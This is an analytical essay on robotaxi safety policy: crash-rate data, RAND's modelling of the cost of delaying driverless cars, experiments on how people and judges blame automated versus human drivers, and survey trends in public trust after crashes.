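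Researchers can learn something without knowing how many miles each company's cars have driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for robotaxis than for human drivers, robotaxis may be relatively good at junctions. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix and still crash ten times as often as anyone else's. The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised driving.

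### Harms that crash rates miss

Crash rates don't include incidents without a collision, such as when robotaxis blocked fire engines in San Francisco or passed school buses in Texas. They also miss some crashes. Waymo counts crashes in which another car hits one of its stopped vehicles, but it leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison leaves out that crash.

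*Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed public comments sent to California's regulator about paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco. Commenters said the cars were unpredictable, broke traffic rules and got in the way of other road users. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of a city, so the comments show what bothers the cars' critics but can't establish how common the problems are.

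Robotaxis might also add traffic, since they drive empty between passengers. The IIHS researchers warn that enough extra driving could cancel the safety benefit. Waymo answers that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% first. It could make a stronger argument from its own figures. If a robotaxi has a fifth of the human crash rate, it would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before it caused more crashes. The extra traffic is more likely to delay other road users, which crash rates don't measure.

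### What waiting costs

If driverless cars are already safer than people, keeping them off the road until they are safer still also costs lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model for estimating how many. The user chooses how fast driving grows, how much ordinary cars improve, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then gives the number of road deaths in each year with and without the cars. In its simplest form, the arithmetic for one year is

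deaths = miles × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*]

where *s* is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, *h* is the human death rate and *a* is the driverless one. Take a country with 35,000 road deaths a year, and suppose a tenth of the driving moves to cars that are 10% safer. That saves 350 lives a year. If the cars are 90% safer, it saves 3,150. Slightly safer cars therefore do little good at first, and the case for releasing them early depends on what happens afterwards.

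RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all the scenarios, and over about 30 years in every one, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles and had worked on Google's, and said this did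 not influence the research.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, driverless cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the late scenario. If developers could reach that standard just as fast with small test fleets and simulation, selling mediocre cars in the meantime would have much less benefit.

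Waymo's history supports the assumption only in part. Waymo needed many millions of miles on public roads, but it reached its present safety record with a few thousand vehicles and never had to put millions of barely better cars into private hands. It largely no longer faces the choice between slightly safer cars now and much safer cars later. Companies whose cars are at the 10% stage may still face it, but no one can tell which companies those are.

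The harm from holding back a car with Waymo's record is easier to estimate. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid about one crash with serious injury or death for every 5 million miles they drive. At 50 million miles a quarter, stopping the whole service for three months would lead to about ten more such crashes if average human drivers drove those miles instead, and fewer if passengers took the train. That number is small compared with the national toll, but it would grow with the fleet.

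### The objection from backlash

An early accident might frighten people into rejecting the cars for years, in which case early release could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Kalra accepts this possibility, and told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt". She thinks the best time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

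Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example. After Three Mile Island, opposition rose steadily and public opinion took more than forty years to recover, according to *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). In the early scenario, a freeze that long, starting soon after the cars went on sale in 2020, would wipe out most of the advantage. Driverless cars have not faced a comparable backlash so far, and Waymo kept growing after the crashes that ended Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

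Kalra and Groves do not list backlash among their model's inputs. A user could simulate it by slowing the cars' adoption, but would have to guess by how much, and the model would not link the delay to any accident.

Others have modelled parts of the problem. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) uses game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices. In its model, the autonomous cars' market share falls as the losses from their crashes rise. When the public worries more about crashes, the market settles at a smaller share and the manufacturer has to spend more on safety to win people over. *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) simulates individual buyers, and varies how fast crashes decline and how often it is unclear who is liable for them. In both models, fear depends on the general level of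 crashes. Neither includes the case the objection raises, in which a single shocking accident halts adoption for years.

Suppose early release carries some chance of a backlash so severe that the cars save nobody before 2070, while late release carries no such risk. By a rough calculation from RAND's two scenarios, early release would then save fewer lives on average only if that chance were above 47%.

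The risk of a backlash is a strong objection to early release only if the backlash would do more damage than deliberately waiting twenty years. If an accident in the 2020s merely pushed the cars back to the late schedule, the result would be roughly the same as under the cautious policy. Waiting doesn't remove the risk either. Even cars 90% safer than human drivers would kill about 2,800 people a year if they did 80% of today's driving, so there would still be a first death that could provoke a backlash.

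The objection is stronger for a company with a poor or unknown record. While its cars are only slightly better than human drivers, they save few lives, so a delay would lead to fewer deaths. If its failures also make people distrust Waymo, they could lead to deaths that Waymo's cars would have prevented.

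## Whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same crash

Even the safest fleet will have crashes, and how people react to a crash depends partly on whom they hold responsible. Experiments that change only whether the driver is a human or a machine can show whether people judge machines more harshly.

In some experiments people blame the machine more, in others they blame the human more, and in a few most of the extra blame goes to the company behind the car. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, observes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison. Differences in what the experiments compared do explain much of the apparent conflict.

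### When a human and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has two drivers, one who steers and another who watches and can override. In one version a machine steers and a human watches, roughly as with Tesla's Autopilot, and in another the roles are reversed. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death.

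Suppose the car is heading for the pedestrian, the driver who is steering does nothing, and the one who is watching does not step in. Both have made a mistake, but people blamed the human more in every experiment:

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma in which either one or five people die | 3.6 |
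| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The first three experiments used people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The fifth repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample, and the gap was a quarter as large. The finding in the paper's title therefore seems to barely hold for the American public.

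The gap arises because people blame a machine less when a human is present. In the first experiment, a machine that was steering scored 68 when another machine was watching and 57 when a human was. In the second, a fully automated car scored 76, and a machine steering under human supervision scored about 60. The machine made the same mistake each time. A manufacturer that removes the human supervisor can therefore expect more blame for the same error.

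A 2021 study by Liu and Du seems to show the opposite. In *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, published by the Society for Risk Analysis, participants read about crashes that either the automation or the human driver of a semi-autonomous car had caused. They blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human who caused a crash. They also considered the automation's crash more severe and less acceptable, and wanted more compensation for the victim, whether the victim was injured or killed.

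Only one party was at fault in this study, whereas both drivers were at fault in the crashes that produced the gaps above. Awad and colleagues also described a crash with one driver at fault, in which the car is on a safe course until the driver who is watching swerves it into the pedestrian. In the first two experiments, that driver received about 60 points more blame than the other one, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

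So the two studies still disagree about crashes where only one party was at fault, possibly because of wording. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du called the automation's failure a "malfunction" and the human's failure "inattentiveness". The human's mistake may have sounded more forgivable, because most drivers have been inattentive at some point, while a malfunction suggests a defective product.

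When a human drives with a machine's help, people seem readier to give the machine credit than blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a 2023 experiment on a driver with an AI assistant, people held an active assistant much less responsible than the driver for a crash (by 1.19 standard deviations), but about equally responsible when the car did not crash.

Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may under-react to failures of driver assistance. They fear that juries would blame the human supervisor and put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when courts blamed crash injuries on bad driving. Manufacturers improved their designs only after the law required cars to protect their occupants. The worry is reasonable, but the gap of 2.6 points in the national sample makes it less pressing than the first two experiments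 suggested.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) explain the idea in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, writing that people may blame human operators disproportionately even though the operators had limited control. The usual example in driving is the Uber crash in Tempe, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

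A human blamed for a crash is a moral crumple zone only if they don't deserve the blame. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, the human monitoring the car could have swerved but didn't. A better test of whether people use the human as a moral crumple zone would be a crash that the human could hardly have prevented.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study, found that people who read about a crash of a partly automated car mainly blamed its driver, even when the driver's ability to avoid the crash had deteriorated. They accepted that the driver was less aware of the situation and less able to intervene. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, they did not hold the driver less responsible for this reason, even when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally.

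Few people can spend hours watching a machine that hardly ever fails without losing focus. If the manufacturer knows this, some of the blame for a supervisor's inattention belongs to whoever designed the task, even if the supervisor agreed to watch the road.

People can be given some blame for a crash even when they had no control over the car. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, including participants from China and South Korea. In each crash a car injured a pedestrian in the same way, but the occupant was either the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

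Participants held the owner or customer of a driverless car more responsible than the passenger in an ordinary taxi, although none of them was driving. This was true whether participants imagined themselves in the story or judged it from outside, and even when the owner or customer was not in the car. Participants thought that someone who uses a driverless car should foresee that it might hurt somebody, but they did not think that person had more control than the taxi passenger.

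This is hard to justify for a robotaxi passenger. Anyone who gets into an ordinary taxi can also foresee that it might hit a pedestrian, and if the robotaxi has a better safety record, its passenger has made the safer choice. Perhaps people expect passengers to justify using a new technology but not taking an ordinary taxi, because taxis are customary.

Professionals may even accept the blame for a self-driving vehicle's crash. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future ambulance that needs nobody at the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 said the crew on board would be most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers hardly changed for emergency journeys. The sample was tiny, and the staff may have been thinking of their professional duties. Still, they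 were judging people like themselves, so hostility towards the human operator can't explain the result.

### When nobody is driving

People direct more blame at the organisations behind a car when it has no human driver. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* (2020), Pöllänen, Read and colleagues had 396 Australians each read one of six versions of a story in which a car on a suburban street hits a pedestrian crossing at a junction. The car is manually driven, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, and the pedestrian is either unhurt or killed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they blamed the driver or user, the pedestrian, the car, its manufacturer and the government.

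Participants blamed the person in the fully autonomous car less than the person in the semi-autonomous or manually driven car. Blame for the manufacturer and the government rose with each step towards full autonomy. Participants blamed the pedestrian most when a human was driving manually. The semi-autonomous version again resembles a moral crumple zone. The researchers told participants that the person in this car only had to take over if the car issued a request, and there was no such request in the story, but participants still blamed that person more than the user of a fully autonomous car.

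The finding about government may help explain official reactions, because officials who expect the public to blame them for a robotaxi crash have more reason to suspend the service than they would after an ordinary taxi crash. Participants also blamed the government more when the pedestrian died, whichever kind of car was involved.

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, measured how much of the extra blame goes to the car and how much to its company. Their 2,647 participants read a story in which two cars collided at a busy junction, for unclear reasons, and the driver of one was injured. Half read that the other car was a taxi with a human driver, and half that it was a self-driving car.

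At first, people gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. After reading five pieces of evidence, such as whether the driver or the car could have foreseen the crash and whether it had tried to prevent it, they blamed the two about equally. The evidence was chosen at random, and about half the participants read that the collision was intentional, which would be implausible for a self-driving car. The result suggests that information can remove a small bias, but it would be more convincing with realistic evidence.

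The self-driving car's company received 68.4 points and the human driver's taxi company received 34.8. This gap of 1.05 standard deviations is more than six times the initial gap between the two drivers.

If people blame a robotaxi company much more than a taxi firm for the same crash, they aren't necessarily biased. A taxi firm's driver makes decisions alone at the wheel, while a robotaxi company is answerable for the software that makes them, so it would be odd to blame the two companies equally. The size of the gap still matters for the backlash, because people who blame a company can turn against its brand, permit and fleet, not just one driver's job.

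Experiments may disagree partly because they give participants different parties to blame. In a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, which Pöllänen and colleagues adapted, people could blame the manufacturer and the government as well as the car. They blamed a self-driving car less than they blamed a human driver in the same crash. If researchers ask only about "the autonomous system", some participants probably use that answer to blame the company.

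### Whether people expect more of machines

One explanation is that people judge all drivers by whether they should have been able to avoid the crash, but have different beliefs about what humans and machines can do. For example, a person who thinks computers react instantly will blame a computer more than a human for failing to brake for a child.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues tested whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same crash in two experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 206 British participants each judged six incidents, such as a child running out between parked cars. Every incident had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an autonomous system with an "impeccable safety record", and the other half read that it was an experienced human with the same record.

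In five of the six incidents, people blamed the autonomous system more than a human driver, by about 0.4 standard deviations judging from the reported statistics. The extra blame appeared only when there was a collision. In the sixth incident, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and people blamed the human driver more, by nearly as much. The researchers suspected that participants expected a human to realise that passengers leaving a bus might cross the road.

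The second experiment, with 200 people, varied how much warning the driver had. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the version with less warning, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. People blamed the machine more when there was little warning and the human more when there was plenty. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the effect was small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.032).

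In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in two studies that people blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was more difficult. But they blamed the automated car more than the human regardless, even though some situations might be harder for a machine and others for a person. This is less favourable to the Cardiff researchers' explanation. They reply that "difficulty" is too crude a measure, since fog and a quarrelling couple at the kerb are difficult in different ways. That may be true, but it also makes their explanation harder to disprove.

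Some crashes follow a deliberate breach of the traffic rules. Human drivers often cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, for example, and most people would approve. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran three experiments in which a human driver or an autonomous car did or did not use this kind of discretion, with good or bad results. People blamed the autonomous car more than the human driver, and trusted it less, for the same illegal manoeuvre. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

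Beliefs about ability don't explain this result very well. If people think machines are worse than humans at judging an unusual situation, they should be more forgiving when a machine judges it badly. They may instead think that a machine should never break the law, even for a good reason. People trust an experienced driver to know when following a rule does more harm than good, but they may not trust a car's software to do the same.

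This leaves the makers of driverless cars in an awkward position. People will complain that a car is stupid if it holds up an ambulance because it never crosses a solid line, but they will blame it more than a human driver if it crosses the line and hits something. Legislators could help by stating when driverless cars may depart from the ordinary rules, which would make the manoeuvre legal and might reduce the extra blame.

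### How judges assign fault and damages

A judge's view of fault, unlike a survey respondent's, can decide who pays for a crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving taxi's sensors. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, so the judges couldn't favour a poorer defendant. The judges also read that the two kinds had similar accident rates.

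In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. The 518 respondents assigned the taxi an average of 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a human drove it. Based on the reported statistics, the difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation.

This could decide whether the pedestrian gets any compensation. In the states where these judges sit, someone who is more than half to blame for an accident recovers nothing. If she lost $10,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, while one who put 43% on it would award her nothing. When the taxi was self-driving, 67% of judges assigned it at least half the fault, compared with 51% when it had a human driver.

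Some judges read a version that named the human driver. They put 39% of the fault on Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie. The difference between Bonnie and the self-driving taxi was not statistically significant, so prejudice against women drivers may have been nearly as strong as whatever counted against the machine.

In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for the pedestrian's pain and suffering. All the judges read the same description of that pain and suffering.

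| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who answered | 172 | 167 |
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Awarded nothing | 9 judges | 21 judges |
| Awarded $1 million or more | 23 judges | 15 judges |

The averages overstate the effect, because the typical award was the same in both cases and the difference came from extreme awards. The effect was statistically significant after Rachlinski and Wistrich transformed the figures to reduce the influence of a few very large awards. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them said they had too little information. The effect was much larger among Republican judges, who awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. Democratic judges averaged $430,000 and $409,000.

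The judges' view of fault is easier to defend than their awards. Glare that stops one self-driving taxi from braking could do the same to every taxi with the same sensors, and engineers could have tested for it, whereas even a careful human may be dazzled. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that a judge might reasonably treat the two differently for such reasons. But compensation for pain should depend on how much the victim suffered, and she suffered equally in both versions. Some judges may have imagined that the self-driving taxi hit her faster because it didn't brake. Others may have used the compensation award to punish the company, although punitive damages exist for that purpose.

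Harsher judgments don't necessarily raise a company's total bill. If robotaxis have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, a company could pay the extra $74,000 in each case and still pay far less per mile than human drivers do. The extra amount would be a serious burden for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

### Crashes that the driverless car did not cause

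Fair judgments of blame when someone else causes a crash matter more for robotaxis than for most drivers. *Rise of the machines*, a paper from the insurance institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Crashes that were someone else's fault therefore make up a larger share of Waymo's total than of a human driver's.

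The experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that how much people blame a machine depends on whether it was at fault. When a machine was steering safely and a human swerved the car into a fatal crash, participants gave the machine about 19 out of 100 points of blame. A machine that made the fatal swerve itself received about 83. A human who had steered safely until the machine swerved received about 21, so participants blamed a machine that was not at fault no more than a human who was not at fault.

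The extra blame appears when the fault is shared or unclear. In the judges' case, the pedestrian was jaywalking. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues that also found more blame for an AI driver than for a human one after a car hit a jaywalker. In the first Cardiff experiment, most of the incidents began when someone or something got in the car's way.

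When fault is partial, automation may also have unexpected effects on how much people blame the other person in the crash. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, participants gave the injured driver of the other car 26.3 points of blame after a collision with a self-driving car and 20.9 after one with a taxi driver. By contrast, the Australian participants blamed a pedestrian less when the car was autonomous. People may have suspected the driver more because a driver can hit a robotaxi, while a pedestrian is usually the one who gets hit.

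None of these stories describes a robotaxi that another car hits at a red light, or a person whom a human driver knocks into a robotaxi's path. The swerving experiments suggest that people who know the facts would blame the other driver, but many people may not know them. Participants in the study by Stojilović and colleagues gave the self-driving car 64 points before they learned who caused the collision, and someone who reads only that a Waymo was in a fatal crash is in a similar position.

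### From written scenarios to real crashes

The table compares the conditions that the experiments tested. Gaps in points refer to 100-point scales.

| Situation | Who receives more blame | Size of the difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine share control and both err | The human | 2.6 points in a national sample, up to 17.5 in others | Awad and colleagues |
| They share control and only one errs | Whichever erred | About 60 points | Awad and colleagues |
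| The automation causes the crash, compared with the human causing it | The automation and its manufacturer | Not given | Society for Risk Analysis |
| A supervisor had little chance to prevent the crash | The supervisor | Not given | *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* |
| Driverless or human-driven car, little warning | The driverless car | Small | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
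| Driverless or human-driven car, plenty of warning | The human driver | Small | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
| Car breaks a traffic rule for a good reason | The driverless car | Not given | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
| Taxi hits a jaywalker | The self-driving taxi | 52% of the fault against 43% | Rachlinski and Wistrich |
| Collision with an unclear cause | The self-driving car, slightly | 4.2 points | Stojilović and colleagues |
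| Company behind the car in that collision | The self-driving car's company | 33.6 points | Stojilović and colleagues |
| Passenger in a robotaxi or an ordinary taxi | The robotaxi passenger | Not given | Zhai and colleagues |

Awad and colleagues think their results carry over to real crashes. After the 2016 Tesla death, the press focused heavily on the human driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, although investigators found no evidence of it. After the Uber death, the press concentrated on the distracted safety driver. Both reactions fit the experiments, but these are only two cases, and people may have blamed the humans because the press drew attention to them.

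Research on whether responses to imaginary cases predict real reactions is mixed. The large discrepancies mostly concern what people would do themselves. Judgements about strangers seem to predict real reactions better, which is encouraging for blame experiments. Awad and colleagues also point out that real news contains upsetting details, and that people hear the views of columnists and community leaders before making up their minds.

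The choice of participants is at least as serious a problem. When Awad and colleagues moved from their fourth experiment to a national sample, the effect shrank by three-quarters. The Cardiff experiments and the study by Stojilović and colleagues used paid online volunteers, and Pöllänen and colleagues recruited through social media, email lists and a pool of students, so their effects might shrink too. The experiment with judges does not have this problem, because it studied the people whose decisions it was about, but they had only a short text and heard no lawyers argue.

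The short stories used in experiments also end at the crash, but much of the anger at a company may come from what it does next. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which a car's behaviour after a collision substantially changed how people judged the crash itself. People thought an automated car should stop, record the accident and call the police. No experiment in the table includes a company that misleads regulators, as California found that Cruise had done.

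Yamazoe and Yamaguchi mention a study of social media posts about automated-vehicle crashes, in which people blamed the driving systems, the human drivers and the publicity for the cars. The blame for systems and drivers matches the experiments. But participants in the experiments could not blame an advertisement, so the experiments may also miss the resentment that comes from broken promises.

Blame also predicts only imperfectly whether people will stop using the cars. In the first Cardiff experiment, people who blamed the autonomous system more trusted it less afterwards, but the correlations were moderate, between −0.31 and −0.49. Participants' prior trust in autonomous cars was almost unrelated to how much they blamed one for a crash, but it strongly predicted how much they trusted the car afterwards.

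## How trust changes after accidents and with experience

In April 2018, a few weeks after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, 73% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% the previous December, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). Both figures come from a survey that AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, has run since 2016. The rise is not clear evidence that an accident damages trust, because the figure had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%.

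### Before and after a crash

Two surveys will usually differ a little by chance, because they reach different people. For two random samples, the margin of error on the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who gave the answer and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in each survey. With shares of 63% and 73% and 1,000 people in each, which is roughly the size of AAA's surveys, the margin is about 4 points. The true rise was therefore probably somewhere between 6 and 14 points.

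Real surveys are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. AAA's 2023 survey of 949 drivers had a margin of 4.3 points (AAA Oregon/Idaho, 2023), whereas the formula for a single random sample gives 3.2. The difference between two such surveys would have a margin of about 6 points, so a 10-point rise is still too large to be explained by chance alone.

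The crash's share of the rise is harder to determine. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any single event to explain it, so other things may have contributed to the rise as well. The December figure may also have been unusually low by chance, in which case the next survey would probably have come out higher even without the crash. Still, the timing makes the crash the most likely main cause.

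The share of drivers who were afraid rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. They had been less afraid than drivers in general, so more of them could lose trust.

Many Americans distrusted self-driving cars before one had killed a pedestrian. In a May 2017 survey, 54% were at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles and 56% said they would not want to ride in one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. Of those unwilling to ride, 42% cited lack of trust or fear of handing control to a machine, and 30% cited other safety concerns.

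The death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot in 2016 seems to have had less effect. News of the crash broke on 30 June. In mid-July the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found interest in self-driving about 3 points lower than six weeks earlier, according to Fortune. A drop that small could easily be due to chance. Awareness of the technology rose by about 10 points, so many people may have first heard of self-driving cars because of a fatal crash and still not turned against them.

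Boston Consulting Group also surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China that July and found no significant change since the previous August. The level of fear in AAA's survey was the same in early 2017 as a year earlier, before the crash, according to Fortune (2017). Fear could still have risen briefly in the summer of 2016 and faded by the winter.

Unlike the Tesla driver, who had chosen to use Autopilot, the pedestrian in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test, which may be why the second death frightened more people. But the comparison is loose because the pollsters asked different questions at different intervals after the two crashes.

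Tweets suggest a much larger change. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analysed over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after two fatal crashes in March 2018, the Uber crash and one involving a Tesla on Autopilot. The share of tweets about self-driving technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%.

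That 32-point rise is three times the rise in AAA's survey, but it does not mean that a third of the public changed their minds. The news may have led some people to tweet about self-driving cars for the first time. A tweet that simply reports a death is also likely to count as negative, whatever its writer thinks of the technology. And 15 days is too short to show whether the mood lasted.

### How long the fear lasts

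A year after the Uber crash, AAA found that 71% of drivers were still afraid of self-driving cars, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. That was 2 points lower than in April 2018, a difference well within the margin of error, so fear had fallen little, if at all. News coverage, by contrast, returned to its usual level within a year.

AAA then changed its method, so the rest of the recovery can't be tracked. AAA Oregon/Idaho warns against comparing later figures with those from before 2020, while Valdosta Today (2023) dates the change to 2021. The figures below for 2021 to 2024 come from Teslarati (2024), and the 2025 figure comes from FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

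| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | After the 2016 Tesla death |
| December 2017 | 63% | Three months before the Uber death |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after the Uber death |
| Early 2019 | 71% | About a year after the Uber death |
| 2021 | 54% | New method |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | More than eight months before the Cruise crash |
| 2024 | 66% | After the Cruise crash |
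| January 2025 | 61% | |

The Cruise crash did not cause the 2023 jump, which was the largest rise in the newer series. AAA interviewed those drivers between 13 and 17 January, and Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco that October.

AAA Oregon/Idaho attributes the jump to different accidents, in which drivers had relied too heavily on driver assistance. This is possible, because many people confuse driver assistance with driverless technology. In the same survey, 22% of Americans expected a system with a name like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, and nearly one in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. People who think Autopilot is a driverless system could reasonably take its crashes as evidence against driverless cars.

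However, AAA's spokespeople gave much the same explanation in other years. In 2018 and 2019 they blamed high-profile incidents, and they did so again in 2024, when fear had fallen slightly, as Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* shows. There are nearly always recent incidents to point to, so the explanation would fit almost any result.

AAA's surveys show no visible rise in fear after the Cruise crash. AAA held its 2023 and 2025 surveys in January, and if it did the same in 2024, drivers answered about three months after the crash. The share who said they were afraid had gone from 68% to 66%. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, which makes a jump like the one in 2018 very unlikely. Perhaps most of the people whom a crash could frighten were already afraid.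 A crash in San Francisco may also have meant less to the rest of the country than the first pedestrian death had.

By January 2025, about half of the 13-point jump in AAA's measure of fear had reversed. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% and then recovered to 13%, according to *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Kelley Blue Book and Puma, 2025). Each single-year improvement is close to the margin of error, but both measures improved. If both are right, fear can take two years or more to subside even when it did not begin with one memorable accident.

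A better way to measure an accident's effect would be to use a survey already under way when it happened. If pollsters interview 300 people a day for ten days and news of a crash breaks on the sixth day, they can compare answers from the first five days with those from the last five. Nothing else is likely to change much in so short a time. Interviewing the same people again six months later would show how many had recovered their trust.

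### Driver assistance, cars and trains

The yearly surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, provide a longer trend with a consistent method. They show that trust has risen in driver assistance and fallen in driverless cars. Between 2019 and 2025, Americans also became more comfortable with the idea of fully automated subways and trains, but less comfortable with every fully automated road vehicle in the survey, including robotaxis, buses and cars of their own.

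People seem to judge each use of automation separately, since trust in driverless trains did not also fall. Trains run on tracks, do not have to avoid cyclists, and have run without drivers in some cities and airports for decades. Robotaxis had also been in the news for passing school buses. The AAA Foundation suggests that coverage of these incidents may have shaped opinion, though its surveys did not test this.

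Most of the respondents were different each year, but 316 drivers answered the question about their preferred level of automation both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Their answers show whether individuals changed their minds. More than half of those who had first preferred Level 4 or Level 5 moved to a lower level. That figure alone is misleading, because someone who starts at the top of a scale can only stay or move down. The totals are more informative. The Foundation's percentages imply the following numbers of people:

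| Preferred level | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 63 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 |
| 4 or 5 | 107 | 80 |

Of the 107 people who had wanted a driverless car, 54 no longer did, and only 27 others had begun to want one. These drivers are not a nationally representative sample, but their answers suggest that trust has declined at least partly because people who were once enthusiastic changed their minds, and not just because different people answered the surveys.

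The Foundation's wider sample supports this. The fall in trust in Levels 4 and 5 was statistically significant among men, and drivers with a bachelor's degree showed a similar decline. Both groups are more likely than others to prefer high levels of automation, so, like the millennials in 2018, they had more trust to lose.

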